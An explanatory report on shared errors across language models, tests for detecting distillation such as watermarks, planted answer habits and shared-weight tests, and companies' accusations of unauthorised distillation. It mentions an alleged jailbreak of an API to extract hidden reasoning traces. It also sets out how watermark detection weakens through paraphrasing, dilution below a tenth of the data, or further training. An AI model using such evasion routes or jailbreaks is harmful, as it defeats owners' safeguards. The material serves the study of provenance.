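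The researchers then checked which features of a pair of models were associated with more agreement. Two models from the same company agreed about 7 points more often on the Hugging Face data and 2 points more often on HELM. On HELM, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed roughly 13 points more often than an average pair. Two accurate models from rival companies can therefore agree more often than two mediocre models from the same company.

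Goel and colleagues reached a similar result with CAPA. They sorted 130 models from the Hugging Face leaderboard into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models in its group from other developers. The questions came from MMLU-Pro and BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks. The more accurate groups had higher CAPA scores, and the trend held in all 14 subjects of MMLU-Pro. Error consistency also rose with accuracy, but a measure of distance between the models' probabilities showed no clear trend.

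If a shared origin were the main cause of shared mistakes, models from the same family should resemble each other far more than models from different families. Two studies report similarity both within and between families. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) measures how strongly right-or-wrong results correlate among 15 models from nine providers. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) tests how 15 open-weight models from five families judge whether fixed claims are true. It reads each model's judgement with a probe, a simple classifier that works on the model's internal activity.

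| Study | Test | Correlation within a family | Correlation across families |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen | Mix of four easier tests | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Chen | MMLU-Pro | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Gorbett and colleagues | True or false claims, first type of probe | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| Gorbett and colleagues | True or false claims, second type of probe | 0.42 | 0.35 |

Models in a family usually share training data and methods, and often an ancestor, but this adds only 0.02 to 0.10 to the correlation. Most of the similarity must come from something that different companies' models have in common. This could be the tests themselves, the web text that everyone uses, or training on the outputs of the same few teacher models.

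Gorbett and colleagues also show why a simple count of shared mistakes is a poor guide to origin. If p₁ and p₂ are the rates at which two models accept false claims and ρ is the correlation between their errors, then

rate at which both accept a false claim = p₁p₂ + ρ · √(p₁(1 − p₁)) · √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Two models with error rates of 10% and 5% would share an error on 0.5% of false claims if their errors were independent. A correlation of 0.26 raises that to 2.2%, and a correlation of 0.36 to 2.9%. The rate of shared errors also depends heavily on each model's own error rate, so two weak models with little in common can share more mistakes than two strong models from one family. In the experiment, pairing models from different families instead of the same one lowered the rate of shared errors from 9.8% to 8.9% with one type of probe and raised it from 8.4% to 8.9% with the other.

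### When the questions cause the likeness

Unrelated models will make some of the same mistakes if a test mixes easy and hard questions. Suppose every model can answer 60 of 100 questions and has an even chance on each of the other 40. Two of these models will each score about 80. They will also agree on about 80 questions, the 60 easy ones and, by luck, about 20 of the hard ones. Their error consistency is 0.375, the same as in the first example, although neither has learned anything from the other.

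*When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) reports that the right-or-wrong results of four models correlate at 0.40 to 0.52, and gives this as a reason to use the other models' results to measure how hard each question is. Another researcher might read the same correlations as evidence of a common origin.

Goel and colleagues tested whether difficulty explained the trend by grouping questions by how many models answered them correctly. CAPA was nearly constant across the groups and rose only slightly for the hardest questions, so difficulty is unlikely to explain the whole trend. Kim and colleagues' measure is less affected by difficulty, because difficulty alone does not make two models choose the same wrong option.

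Faulty answer keys can make models appear to share mistakes. If the key says B and the truth is C, two good models will both answer C and both be marked wrong. Suppose that 3% of the questions in a four-option test have a wrong key and that the models are otherwise unrelated. Two models that answer half the questions correctly would then give the same answer on about 34% of the questions both are marked wrong on, barely above the one third expected by chance. Two models that answer 90% correctly would match on about 73%, because most of their recorded errors would be questions where they were right and the key was wrong. A few bad keys can therefore produce the pattern that both leaderboard studies found, in which better models make more similar mistakes. In Goel and colleagues' data, CAPA rises only slightly on the hardest questions, where wrong keys would be most common. This suggests that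 bad keys are not the main cause there, but confirming it would require checking the keys.

Some wrong answers are also more plausible than others. Models that get the capital of Australia wrong will choose Sydney far more often than Perth, whatever they were trained on. If 70% of models that answer a question wrongly choose one option, 20% a second and 10% a third, two unrelated models that both answer wrongly will match 54% of the time (0.49 + 0.04 + 0.01). The baseline of one third assumes that wrong answers are spread evenly, so the 60% on HELM may be much closer to chance than it looks. Kim and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, noting that more accurate models may choose wrong answers that are closer to correct, and that their measure doesn't allow for some questions being harder than others.

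Question format can also affect which mistakes models share. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) looked for groups of questions that models tend to get right or wrong together, as would happen if several models lacked the same knowledge. Across 24 models, the largest pattern beyond general skill was a preference for certain answer letters. When Ali rotated the options, the pattern followed the letter rather than the question, and it depended on a single small model, Llama-3.2-1B. The remaining pattern was barely detectable and came largely from that model and two pairs of near-duplicate models. If many of the models had inherited a particular teacher's gaps, the pattern would probably have been stronger, though a sample of 24 could miss a few related models.

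*Response drift across frontier large language models* (Aledhari, Aledhari and colleagues, 2026) seems to show the opposite. Forty-seven raters compared ten models' answers to 62 questions against expert reference answers. Eight models, including ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Qwen, had profiles that correlated at 0.84 even after the researchers controlled for question difficulty, while Claude and Gemini resembled neither the eight nor each other. But the eight models' ratings averaged less than 2 out of 5, worse than random ratings would produce. Scores that low for leading models suggest that the raters were responding to something other than correctness, perhaps how closely an answer followed the form of the reference, so the study is weak evidence about shared mistakes.

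### Forecasts

Forecasting questions have no lettered options, so models can't be drawn to the same wrong one. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of 568 events from the forecasting site Metaculus whose outcomes were already known. The error on each question was the model's probability minus the outcome, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. Errors correlated at 0.82 between GPT-4o and Claude, 0.75 between GPT-4o and Gemini, and 0.74 between Claude and Gemini. Removing questions whose outcomes the models had probably seen in training left the average correlation almost unchanged. Spiro compares these figures with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, a range from earlier research on other questions.

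The method of calculation accounts for much of the correlation. Each model's error is its forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for both models, so their errors move together even if their forecasts do not. If 40% of the events happened and two forecasters wrote down unrelated numbers with a standard deviation of 0.2, without reading the questions, their errors would still correlate at about 0.86. Zero is therefore the wrong baseline for the study's correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. A fairer test would compare the forecasts separately for events that happened and events that did not.

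In the same study, all three models overestimated how often events would happen, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. Spiro also compared the models' average bias in five subject areas with that of human forecasters on questions resolved before ChatGPT was released, and found a correlation of 0.87. If the models learned this bias from human writing, they could share it without any company having copied another. With only five subject areas, however, the correlation could be a coincidence.

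### When every model fails

Comparing models two at a time can miss part of the picture. Chen proves that pairwise correlations cannot determine how often a group of three or more models all fail on the same question. Four questions are enough to show why:

| Question | First set: models that fail | Second set: models that fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B and C | none |
| 2 | A only | A and B |
| 3 | B only | A and C |
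| 4 | C only | B and C |

In both sets, every model fails on two questions and every pair fails together on one, so the pairwise correlations are identical. But all three models fail together on one question in the first set and on none in the second.

Chen tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and DeepSeek V4, on 330 competition mathematics problems. All 67 failed on the same 17 problems, or 5.2%. A standard statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs of models predicted about 7 such shared failures. Chen attributes the excess to a common cause that makes all models fail at once. Eighteen models also attempted 63 hard programming problems, and all of them failed on the same 5.

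A few problems too hard for every current model would produce this result, and so would a few marked incorrectly. The best model scored only 83.6% on the mathematics problems, which seems low for a group that included GPT-5.5, so some of the 17 shared failures may be correct answers that the automatic marker rejected. Chen had already replaced an earlier marking program that misjudged one model's accuracy by 26 points. Distillation is a less plausible explanation, because models from all 21 providers would have had to inherit the same failures.

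Chen also shows how much question format affects shared failure. Each of 130 multiple-choice science questions was answered correctly by at least one of 52 models, but with so many models, at least one was almost certain to guess correctly. Chen then removed the options from 79 of these questions and had a panel of five language models mark the answers. There were 10 questions that every model got wrong. Multiple-choice tests can therefore make models look more different than they are when none of them knows the answer.

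### Open-ended answers

Close matches between models are more striking when a request has no correct answer, because the models have more room to differ. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 answers from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests from real users. They converted each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and measured how close the lists were. Answers from different models to the same request had average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82, while answers to unrelated requests score 0.1 to 0.2.

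When asked to describe a range of iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both used the phrases "Elevate your iPhone with our" and "with bold, eye-catching". Jiang and colleagues suggest shared data sources or contamination by AI-written text as possible causes of the overlap, but did not test either. DeepSeek's answers were also about as similar to Qwen's (0.82) as to GPT-4o's (0.81), so the scores do not identify one likely teacher.

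Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that answers to unrelated requests are the wrong comparison, because two answers about iPhone cases will share vocabulary and form even if their ideas differ. They found that 20% to 32% of pairs of answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same request passed the 0.8 threshold used by Jiang and colleagues. Pairs from Jiang and colleagues' study passed it two to three times as often, so an effect remained after the correction.

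Schaeffer and colleagues also repeated the study's best-known example with 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, which wrote 750 metaphors about time. A river appeared in 80.5% of them. That metaphor is not evidence of a teacher model, since people have compared time to a river for centuries and every developer's training text contains many examples.

Neither study asked people to answer the same requests, so neither shows how much of the sameness is peculiar to models. Wenger and Kenett, whom Kim and colleagues cite, made this comparison for creative tasks and found that models' answers were much more similar to one another than people's were. Models thus seem to exaggerate habits already found in human writing, and the tuning that makes them helpful may cause this even when no model is trained on another's outputs.

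### Shared text and shared teachers

Shared training data could lead two models to make the same mistake in several ways. Both may have been trained on the same human text or the same AI-written text from the public web, or one developer may have deliberately trained its model on another model's answers.

AI-written web text complicates any accusation of distillation based on similarity between models. A user posts a chatbot's answer on a forum, a crawler collects the page, and a developer that has never sent a request to that chatbot trains a model on it. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) studies such text in Common Crawl, a public archive whose filtered text is used to train most widely used language models. Of the archive's 194.9 billion page captures, 112.7 billion contained enough text to analyse. A developer that trains on this archive is training on the outputs of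 other companies' models, whether or not it intends to. Researchers could estimate the effect by comparing models whose training text ends before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 with similar models trained on later text.

Comparing only models from different developers does not rule out deliberate distillation. Goel and colleagues chose that comparison to avoid confounding from distillation, and it does exclude cases where a company trains a small model on its own larger one. But two companies can both train on a third company's outputs, or one can train on the other's. Open datasets such as Alpaca, which contains an OpenAI model's answers, make this easy even for developers who never use OpenAI's API.

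Goel and colleagues compared a 7-billion-parameter Falcon model with Llama and Mistral models of similar size and accuracy. Before instruction tuning, the training that teaches a model to follow requests, CAPA was 0.04 with Llama and 0.02 with Mistral. For the instruction-tuned versions it was 0.17 and 0.16. The researchers suggest that the developers used similar instruction data, and such data often includes other models' answers. But tuning may also make models more confident, and CAPA rises with confidence. Even two identical models would have a CAPA of 0 if both gave 70% to the right option and 10% to each of three others on every question. The rise after tuning is therefore weak evidence that developers share training material.

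Controlled experiments can show whether a teacher's mistakes pass to its student. *ErrOPD* (2026) fine-tuned a teacher to sometimes stop a list after the seventh item. One such teacher did so in 2.25% of its answers. A student trained with the forward divergence, which makes it cover everything the teacher writes, made the same mistake in 99 of 6,400 answers (1.55%). A student trained with the reverse divergence never made it. Copying a teacher's text is a form of forward training, so a black-box student should also inherit errors.

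A distilled model may share few mistakes with its teacher, because filtering the teacher's outputs removes wrong answers the model could have inherited, and reinforcement learning may correct others. A low error correlation therefore does not rule out distillation.

A shared teacher doesn't necessarily make students alike, either. *Different Corpora, Different Skills?* (2026) describes small models trained on two different bodies of text, with and without help from the same pair of teachers. On a test of keeping track of objects in a story, the students without teachers scored 26.1 and 23.1. With teachers and the smaller of two amounts of training text, they scored 37.1 and 14.8, so distillation widened the gap from 3 points to 22. With more text, distillation had almost no effect. These total scores on one test don't show whether the students made the same mistakes, but they make it risky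 to assume that a shared teacher affects all its students in the same way.

Shared mistakes also affect how much a student can gain from a teacher's answers. Goel and colleagues trained larger models on the answers of smaller ones across 15 tasks. The larger model improved more when the two models' mistakes were less similar before training. The correlation between similarity and improvement was −0.85, or −0.35 after controlling for the gap in accuracy. If leading models already make most of the same mistakes, they have less to learn from each other's answers. The result may not apply to a weaker student with a stronger teacher, which is the usual arrangement in disputes between companies.

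### Convergence on the same picture of the world

Another explanation is the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) describes it as the idea that models move towards the same statistical picture of the world as they become more capable, even when their designs and training data differ. A representation is the list of numbers a model computes internally for an input. If two models place "dog" near "wolf" and far from "teapot", their representations have something in common, even if one model learned from text and the other from photographs.

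Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that part of the evidence for convergence comes from the way researchers measure similarity. Larger networks get higher similarity scores just because of their size. The researchers corrected for this by shuffling the data, so that the two models' representations of the same input no longer lined up, and measuring how much similarity remained by chance. After the correction, the apparent convergence of whole representations largely disappeared. Models still agreed on which items are nearest neighbours, but not on how far apart those neighbours are.

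This weaker form of convergence could explain some shared mistakes. Two models that both place Sydney close to "Australian capital" would make the same error even if neither had been trained on the other's text. But convergence on the truth cannot by itself explain why models agree when they are wrong. Gwern's point that there are fewer right answers than wrong ones, for example, explains why good models agree on correct answers. CAPA and Kim and colleagues' measure are designed to discount that kind of agreement.

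### Which comparisons separate the explanations

Each method removes some explanations and leaves others.

| Comparison | What it removes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Subtract chance agreement | High accuracy | Every other cause |
| Use only models from different developers | A common ancestor or teacher within one company | Common web text, distillation between companies |
| Rotate the answer options | Preference for a letter | Hard questions, tempting answers, shared text |
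| Control for question difficulty | Questions that most models fail | Tempting wrong answers, shared text |
| Check the answer key by hand | Right answers marked wrong | Tempting wrong answers, shared text |
| Give people the same questions | Mistakes that people make too | Habits of models, whether copied or learned separately |
| Train identical students with and without a teacher | Everything except the teacher | Whether a company actually used that teacher |

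Only the last comparison isolates the effect of distillation, and outsiders cannot perform it on a finished commercial model. The leaderboard studies use the first two, sometimes with a check for difficulty. They show that models from different companies make similar mistakes more often than simple chance predicts, but not how much of the excess comes from the web, the test or the use of rivals' outputs.

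Pairs with unusually high agreement are more revealing than the average. On HELM, Meta's Llama 3.2 90B vision model and its Llama 3.1 70B model gave the same answer on 97% of the questions they both got wrong, as expected, since Meta built one from the other. Kim and colleagues also found that Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X V3, from the company Writer, matched on 99.87%, giving the same wrong answer to about 3,100 questions and different wrong answers to only about four. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two models. Hard questions and common web text cannot explain a match this close, because they affect every pair and the average pair matched only 60% of the time. The match could come from shared weights, a licensing arrangement or an error in the leaderboard's records. Telling these apart takes a test that compares a suspected model with a particular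 candidate source.

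## Tests for whether one model was trained on another's outputs

In a provenance test, the tester names a suspect model and a possible teacher, then works out how often a model unconnected to that teacher would resemble it as closely as the suspect does. Researchers have published many such tests since 2025, mostly on small models. Users tend to notice less formal signs first, such as a chatbot that gives a rival's name when asked who made it.

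### Names, phrases and style

*Just Ask* (2026) reports that 11 of 41 models named a developer other than their real one. Five named OpenAI, four DeepSeek and four Anthropic, and some named more than one company. Baidu's ERNIE named "OpenCore AI", which seems to be made up. *Just Ask* interprets this pattern as a sign that text from the best-known labs dominates fine-tuning data.

A model can learn from chatbot answers on the public web, not just from an API, that AI assistants are usually made by OpenAI. It may then say the same about itself unless its developer trains it to answer differently. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (2024) records a model called Spark introducing itself as ChatGPT and considers three explanations: the service may secretly run OpenAI's model, the developer may have copied that model, or the answer may be a hallucination.

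A model that identifies itself correctly may still have been trained on another model's outputs, because its developer can delete rivals' names from the training text. Microsoft deliberately trained Phi-4 partly on GPT outputs, yet Phi-4 did not get the highest score on a test of identity confusion in *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation* (2025). The same paper reports that Alibaba's Qwen-Max identified itself as Claude under adversarial prompting, but that most models mentioned neither Claude nor OpenAI.

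Style is also weak evidence that one model was trained on another's outputs. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) mentions that AI models often use the construction "this isn't X, it's Y" and the word "quietly". Models from many companies share these habits, so the habits suggest that a model has learned from AI text but don't show which model wrote it.

Similarity between two models' answers can be misleading evidence that one was trained on the other's outputs. In *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained 19 students on known teachers, then tried to pick each student's teacher from four candidates by comparing the meaning of the answers. This worked every time when the teacher was Llama 3.3 70B, one time in six when it was Qwen3-8B, and never when it was OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B. Guessing would have been right one time in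 four. In *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) report that models trained separately on similar data can behave more alike than a model and one derived from it.

### Watermarks that reach the student

A watermark is a secret pattern that the teacher model's owner can look for. When two words fit a sentence equally well, such as "overcast" and "grey" in a remark about the weather, a model normally picks between them using a random number. Anthropic's method, a version of Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text, replaces the random number with one calculated from a secret key and the few preceding words. Readers don't notice the difference, but someone with the key can check whether the word choices in a long text match the key more often than they would by chance.

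Suppose a watermark uses a key and only the last two words to choose which word the teacher should favor next, and after "cold and" it chooses "grey". A student trained on thousands of the teacher's answers will learn to prefer "grey" after those words, whereas a different key might have taught it "overcast". Researchers call text radioactive if training on it leaves this kind of trace in the student. If the watermark uses more of the preceding words, each combination comes up less often and the student has fewer examples of it to learn from.

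Chang, Elsahar and colleagues (2026), in *Watermark Basins*, developed a test at Meta that needs the key, access to the teacher and the suspect's text. The tester collects the suspect's answers to about 1,900 questions. The teacher answers a separate set of questions, once under the true key and once under each of 999 decoy keys that it never used for customers. For each collection of text, the tester calculates how the weights of a small third model would have to change to make that text more probable. After removing the changes that text from unmarked models also produces, the tester ranks the keys by how well their changes match the suspect's:

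p = (1 + number of decoy keys that match at least as well as the true key) / (number of decoy keys + 1)

If the true key comes first, p is 1/1,000, meaning this would happen only once in a thousand cases with a model that had never learned from marked text.

Chang and colleagues tried this test on 1,200 student models that had learned mathematics from one teacher model. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, it caught 79% of them when the key used one preceding token and 45% when it used three. An older test, which counts the words the key favours, caught 29% and 1.3% respectively. Most of the students missed were very small models that had failed to learn the task.

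Detection dropped to chance level when a tenth or less of the training examples carried the watermark. A developer who mixes several teachers' answers with its own data might therefore escape detection. A model that picked up a little watermarked text from the public web would probably pass too, which gives some protection against false accusations. Further supervised training on unmarked text hid most of the signal, as did rewriting the teacher's answers before training, but reinforcement learning left it almost intact. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the test caught no more than 5% of the students trained on mathematics when the tester asked about programming or general conversation. Passing in one subject therefore doesn't show that a model wasn't trained on a teacher's answers in another.

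The watermark on Claude's text has further limits. Anthropic, which adopted it to comply with the EU's AI Act, notes that code carries less of it because exact text leaves few free choices of wording. Programming answers, some of the most useful material for a student model, would therefore be among the hardest to trace. Anthropic introduced the watermark in August 2026, too late to mark the outputs used in the campaigns it had alleged that February. According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, a detected mark is not conclusive, and text without one may still have come from Claude.

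A watermark can also be part of the model's weights. Many large models are mixtures of experts, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small sub-networks. In *WoE Wrote It?*, te Lintelo, Wu and Picek (2026) trained three secretly chosen experts to favour words on a secret list. To check a text, the owner runs it through the marked model, notes where those experts would have been active, and tests whether the words that follow are on the list more often than an unmarked copy of the model would predict.

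Te Lintelo and colleagues set out to trace stolen weights, but they also tested distillation. They trained a Llama model with no experts of its own on 40,000 passages from a marked teacher. The test flagged 79% or 81% of the student's texts, depending on the teacher, compared with 1.3% to 1.4% of texts from students of unmarked teachers. These rates are for single texts. Testing 100 texts from one suspect would give much stronger evidence, since about 80 would be flagged if the suspect had learned from the marked teacher and one or two if it had not.

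Paraphrasing cut the detection rate for the marked model's own text from over 90% to 35% for one model and 57% for the other. After 1,000 steps of further training on ordinary web text, the detection rate was still 60% to 66%.

### Planting a habit in the teacher

The owner can also give the teacher a distinctive way of organising its answers. *The Shape of Ownership* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes one version, called PROSE. The owner picks a subject, such as school mathematics, and writes private templates for the last sentence of an answer. Each template fixes how the parts of the sentence relate, such as the calculation and the result, but leaves the wording free. The owner then fine-tunes the teacher on answers that fit the templates, mixed with ordinary ones to keep the habit within that subject.

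To examine a suspect, the owner asks it 100 new questions in the subject and counts the answers that fit a template. Sun and colleagues estimated that an unmarked model would fit by accident at most 2.95% of the time. They set the threshold so that the chance of a false alarm is at most 0.1%:

100 · 0.0295 + √((100/2) · ln(1/0.001)) ≈ 21.5, rounded up to 22

They then trained students on 1,000 of the marked teacher's answers and varied how many were about school mathematics. When 5% of the answers, or 50, were about mathematics, the student fitted a template on 57 of the 100 questions, far above the threshold. With larger shares, the count levelled off at around 90. A student that had seen no mathematics answers tested as unmarked. Five other planted-signature methods failed to detect any of the students, mostly because those methods depend on particular questions that a distiller would have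 no reason to ask.

Unlike subliminal learning, this test should work even if the teacher and student have different base models, because the habit is visible in the text. Sun and colleagues note that each new subject needs its own templates, and that someone who learned the templates or watched many of the owner's checks could remove the habit. The owner must also plant the habit before anyone collects the answers.

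### Tests of shared weights

Some provenance tests check whether models were built from the same weights. That differs from distillation, in which a rival usually starts from its own weights and uses only the other model's text.

In *Stemma*, Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026) use shared wrong answers in a way that avoids several of the problems with comparing mistakes on ordinary benchmarks. From 3,000 multiple-choice questions, they select 40 for which the source model picks the same wrong answer regardless of the order of the options, leaving out mistakes that an unrelated model also often makes. They then ask the suspect model each question with the options in four different orders and count how often it chooses the source's wrong answer.

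Selecting the questions greatly widens the gap in agreement between related and unrelated models. On 40 random questions, a model derived from Qwen2.5-7B agreed with it 32 times, and an unrelated model did so 21 times. On 40 selected questions, the counts were 39 and 10. Across 770 pairs of public models, the method identified 87.8% of related pairs with a 1% false-alarm rate.

Two models are "related" here if they were built from the same weights. The benchmark includes a Mistral model that someone trained on a DeepSeek model's answers, and it classifies that model as a relative of Mistral. A model that a rival built from its own weights and trained on Claude's answers would count as unrelated to Claude, so a negative result would not show whether it was distilled from Claude. Zhang and colleagues did not test suspects whose developers try to evade the method, and they warn against using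 a score as the only basis for an accusation.

Kuditipudi and colleagues found a way to rule out shared public text as the explanation for similarity between two models. If Alice trains a model on documents in a random order, it will give slightly higher probabilities to the later documents, because models memorize recent training text slightly better. If Bob builds on her weights, his model will show the same trend. If he trains a model from scratch, even on the same documents, its probabilities should not follow Alice's order.

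The method requires Alice's training data in its original order and Bob's probabilities for that data, which a tester can estimate from text answers. The correlations are tiny, from 0.001 to 0.1, but become statistically clear over enough documents. The test gave a p-value of about one in 100 million or less for all but six of more than 40 fine-tuned versions of the open Pythia and OLMo models. It also indicated that the makers of Pythia had trained one widely used model on a different version of the data from the one in its documentation.

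Neither version of the test is likely to catch an ordinary distilled student. All of Bob's models in these experiments began with Alice's weights, whereas a student trained only on her model's answers could pick up the order of her documents only from faint traces in that text. Even with text from an unmodified copy of Alice's model, one version of the test needed several hundred thousand tokens. The other needed only a few hundred, but Alice had to retrain part of her model several times, and the test lost its power after Bob trained his model a modest amount further.

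### Comparing a suspect with models of known history

Even if the owner planted nothing in advance, a tester can check whether the suspect model assigns unusually high probability to the teacher's text. The tester has to compare that probability with a baseline, because some text is easy for every model to predict.

Chen and Du (2026), in *Poster*, trained 50 small models on a teacher's reasoning about 500 questions and another 50 on ordinary reference answers to the same questions, then checked which group a suspect model resembled. The two groups overlapped heavily on any one question but separated completely over all 500, and the test classified every suspect correctly. Its false-alarm rate was 2%, the lowest possible with 50 comparison models, and reaching 0.1% would take 999.

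Chen and Du assume that the owner has a record of questions the suspect's developer sent, and that the tester can imitate the suspect's training. They also note that training so many models is expensive when the suspect is large. None of the comparison models had learned from a different teacher, so a suspect trained on another company's reasoning traces might look more like the distilled group than like the models that saw only reference answers.

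Rawat and colleagues use an earlier version of the suspect instead. For each candidate teacher, they calculate

gain = earlier version's loss on the teacher's text − suspect's loss on the same text

where the loss is the model's cross-entropy. Suppose the loss on teacher A's text falls from 1.2 to 0.9 between the two versions, while the loss on teacher B's text falls from 1.1 to 1.0. The gains are 0.3 and 0.1, so A is the better match, even though a general improvement in the model would have lowered both losses.

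This method picked the right teacher for all 19 of the students on which the similarity measures had been unreliable. Deciding whether a student had a teacher is harder, because one candidate always ranks first, even when the student had no teacher. Rawat and colleagues therefore count a model as distilled only if the same teacher leads the runner-up by a large enough margin on two separate sets of prompts. They also found that OpenAI's o1 and o3 use unusual characters so often that their students use them too.

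In the experiments, each student learned from one teacher in its last stage of training. A commercial model may have several teachers at several stages, and its earlier version may already have learned from the teacher in question, which would shrink the gain.

### What a positive result is worth

The tests differ in what they need and in what their error rates count.

| Test | Needed from the suspect | Needed from the teacher's side | Detected | False alarms |
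|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chang and colleagues | Text | Secret key, access to the teacher | 45% to 79% of students | 0.1% |
| te Lintelo and colleagues | Text | Marked and unmarked copies of the teacher | 79% to 81% of a student's texts | 1.3% to 1.4% |
| Sun and colleagues | Text | Private templates | Every student with at least 5% of its examples on the subject | At most 0.1% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Text | Source model's probabilities | 88% of pairs with shared weights | 1% |
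| Kuditipudi and colleagues | Probabilities or text | Training data in order | Most models with shared weights | About one in 100 million |
| Chen and Du | Probabilities or text | Record of the developer's questions | Every student | 2% |
| Rawat and colleagues | Probabilities, and those of an earlier version | Teacher's text | Right teacher for 19 of 19 students | Not applicable, as a teacher was always present |

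When a test has a 1% false-alarm rate, far more than 1% of its accusations can be wrong. Suppose a regulator tests 200 models, 10 of which were trained on a particular teacher's outputs, and the test catches 80% of such models. It would miss 2 of those 10 and flag the other 8, along with about 2 of the 190 models that weren't trained on the teacher's outputs, so roughly one accusation in five would be wrong.

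| Distilled models among 200 | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Flagged rightly | Flagged wrongly | Share of accusations that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 80% | 1% | 8 | 1.9 | 81% |
| 10 | 80% | 5% | 8 | 9.5 | 46% |
| 10 | 45% | 0.1% | 4.5 | 0.2 | 96% |
| 2 | 80% | 1% | 1.6 | 2.0 | 45% |

The third row uses the detection rate from the weaker case in Chang and colleagues' experiment. That test misses more than half of the student models, but an accusation based on it is more reliable than one based on the 80% test, because it so rarely flags a model that wasn't trained on the other's outputs.

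Other evidence changes the calculation:

odds after a positive result = odds before × (detection rate / false-alarm rate)

In the first row, the odds of distillation before the test are 10 to 190, and a positive result multiplies them by 80, to about 4 to 1. If account records had already made the odds even, the same result would raise them to 80 to 1. Testing each suspect against several teachers weakens a positive result, because every extra comparison is another chance of a false alarm, so Rawat and colleagues correct for the number of candidates.

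These tests assume that the false-alarm rate measured in the laboratory also holds outside it. Te Lintelo and colleagues used only text from the unmarked teacher to set a threshold meant to give 1% false alarms, but it flagged 4.7% of human-written text. They solved this by calibrating on four kinds of text that should not be flagged. However, a commercial model with an unknown training history may resemble none of the examples a tester has used.

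### Disputed commercial models

Nearly all of these results come from models that the researchers trained themselves or from public models with a documented history. Rawat and colleagues came closest to publishing a test of a disputed commercial model when they also applied their method to Alibaba's QwQ, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS. They report new evidence of "potential distillation relationships" involving all three. One of the researchers works at OpenAI, which competes with Alibaba and DeepSeek.

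DeepSeek-R1 was the best match for Alibaba's QwQ-32B among the candidates. DeepSeek released R1 under a licence that allows distillation, so this result, even if correct, would not show that Alibaba broke any terms. The true teacher might also be a different model related to R1, since the candidates may have been trained on one another's outputs.

The method needs the suspected model's probabilities, so outsiders can't use it on a model that returns only text. This is less of an obstacle with Chinese developers, many of whom publish their weights. Even so, apart from this study, nobody appears to have published a provenance test with a stated error rate on a disputed commercial model, and no company has released a watermark result against a rival. Companies that make accusations rely mainly on evidence from their customers' accounts and requests.

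## What companies and governments report about unauthorised distillation

Public accusations of unauthorised distillation depend almost entirely on providers' records of which accounts sent requests, how many they sent and what they asked for. The accusers have published totals and summaries, but outsiders have not seen the records themselves.

### Accusations up to the summer of 2026

In early 2025, soon after DeepSeek released R1, OpenAI accused it of jailbreaking OpenAI's API to obtain hidden reasoning traces, according to Lambert's analysis on Interconnects. Many people found this funny because of how OpenAI had gathered its own training text. A headline in 404 Media read "OpenAI Furious DeepSeek Might Have Stolen All the Data OpenAI Stole From Us". *Distilling the arguments down*, an essay on AI and copyright, recalls that the American companies quickly stopped complaining in public.

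In a February 2026 memo to the House Select Committee on China, OpenAI said that DeepSeek employees had found ways round its access restrictions and collected outputs to train a competing model, according to Maldonado's *The United States Needs a Strategic Response to Adversarial AI Distillation*. Yusuf Mahmood, who testified before the committee in April, also cites the memo.

On 23 February, Anthropic reported that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had distilled Claude through more than 16 million exchanges, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the companies had used resellers that run large numbers of accounts under false identities.

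Anthropic linked the accounts to the three companies through IP addresses, request metadata, and the infrastructure behind the requests. In some cases other providers had seen the same actors. Anthropic traced the DeepSeek accounts to particular researchers, and matched request metadata in the Moonshot campaign to the public profiles of senior staff. It compared the timing of the MiniMax campaign with that company's published product plans. Anthropic released a new Claude model while the MiniMax campaign was still running, and MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

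Google has reported attempts too. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) mentions a threat tracker on distillation that Google published earlier that year. Lambert thinks Google probably stopped showing users Gemini's full reasoning traces because it feared distillation.

The White House made a similar accusation on 23 April, when its science adviser, Kratsios, wrote in a memo that foreign entities "principally based in China" were running industrial-scale campaigns to distil American models (WYSU, 2026). PC Gamer quotes him as writing that the government "has information indicating" this, but the government has not published the information. It promised to share what it knew with American developers. Kratsios also described distilled models as having "fragile foundations" (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026), which is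 somewhat at odds with the alarm in the rest of the memo.

The State Department then sent its diplomats a cable asking them to raise the subject with foreign governments. According to TechRadar, the cable mentioned DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, the companies Anthropic had accused two months earlier. The government may have confirmed Anthropic's findings with its own intelligence or just repeated them.

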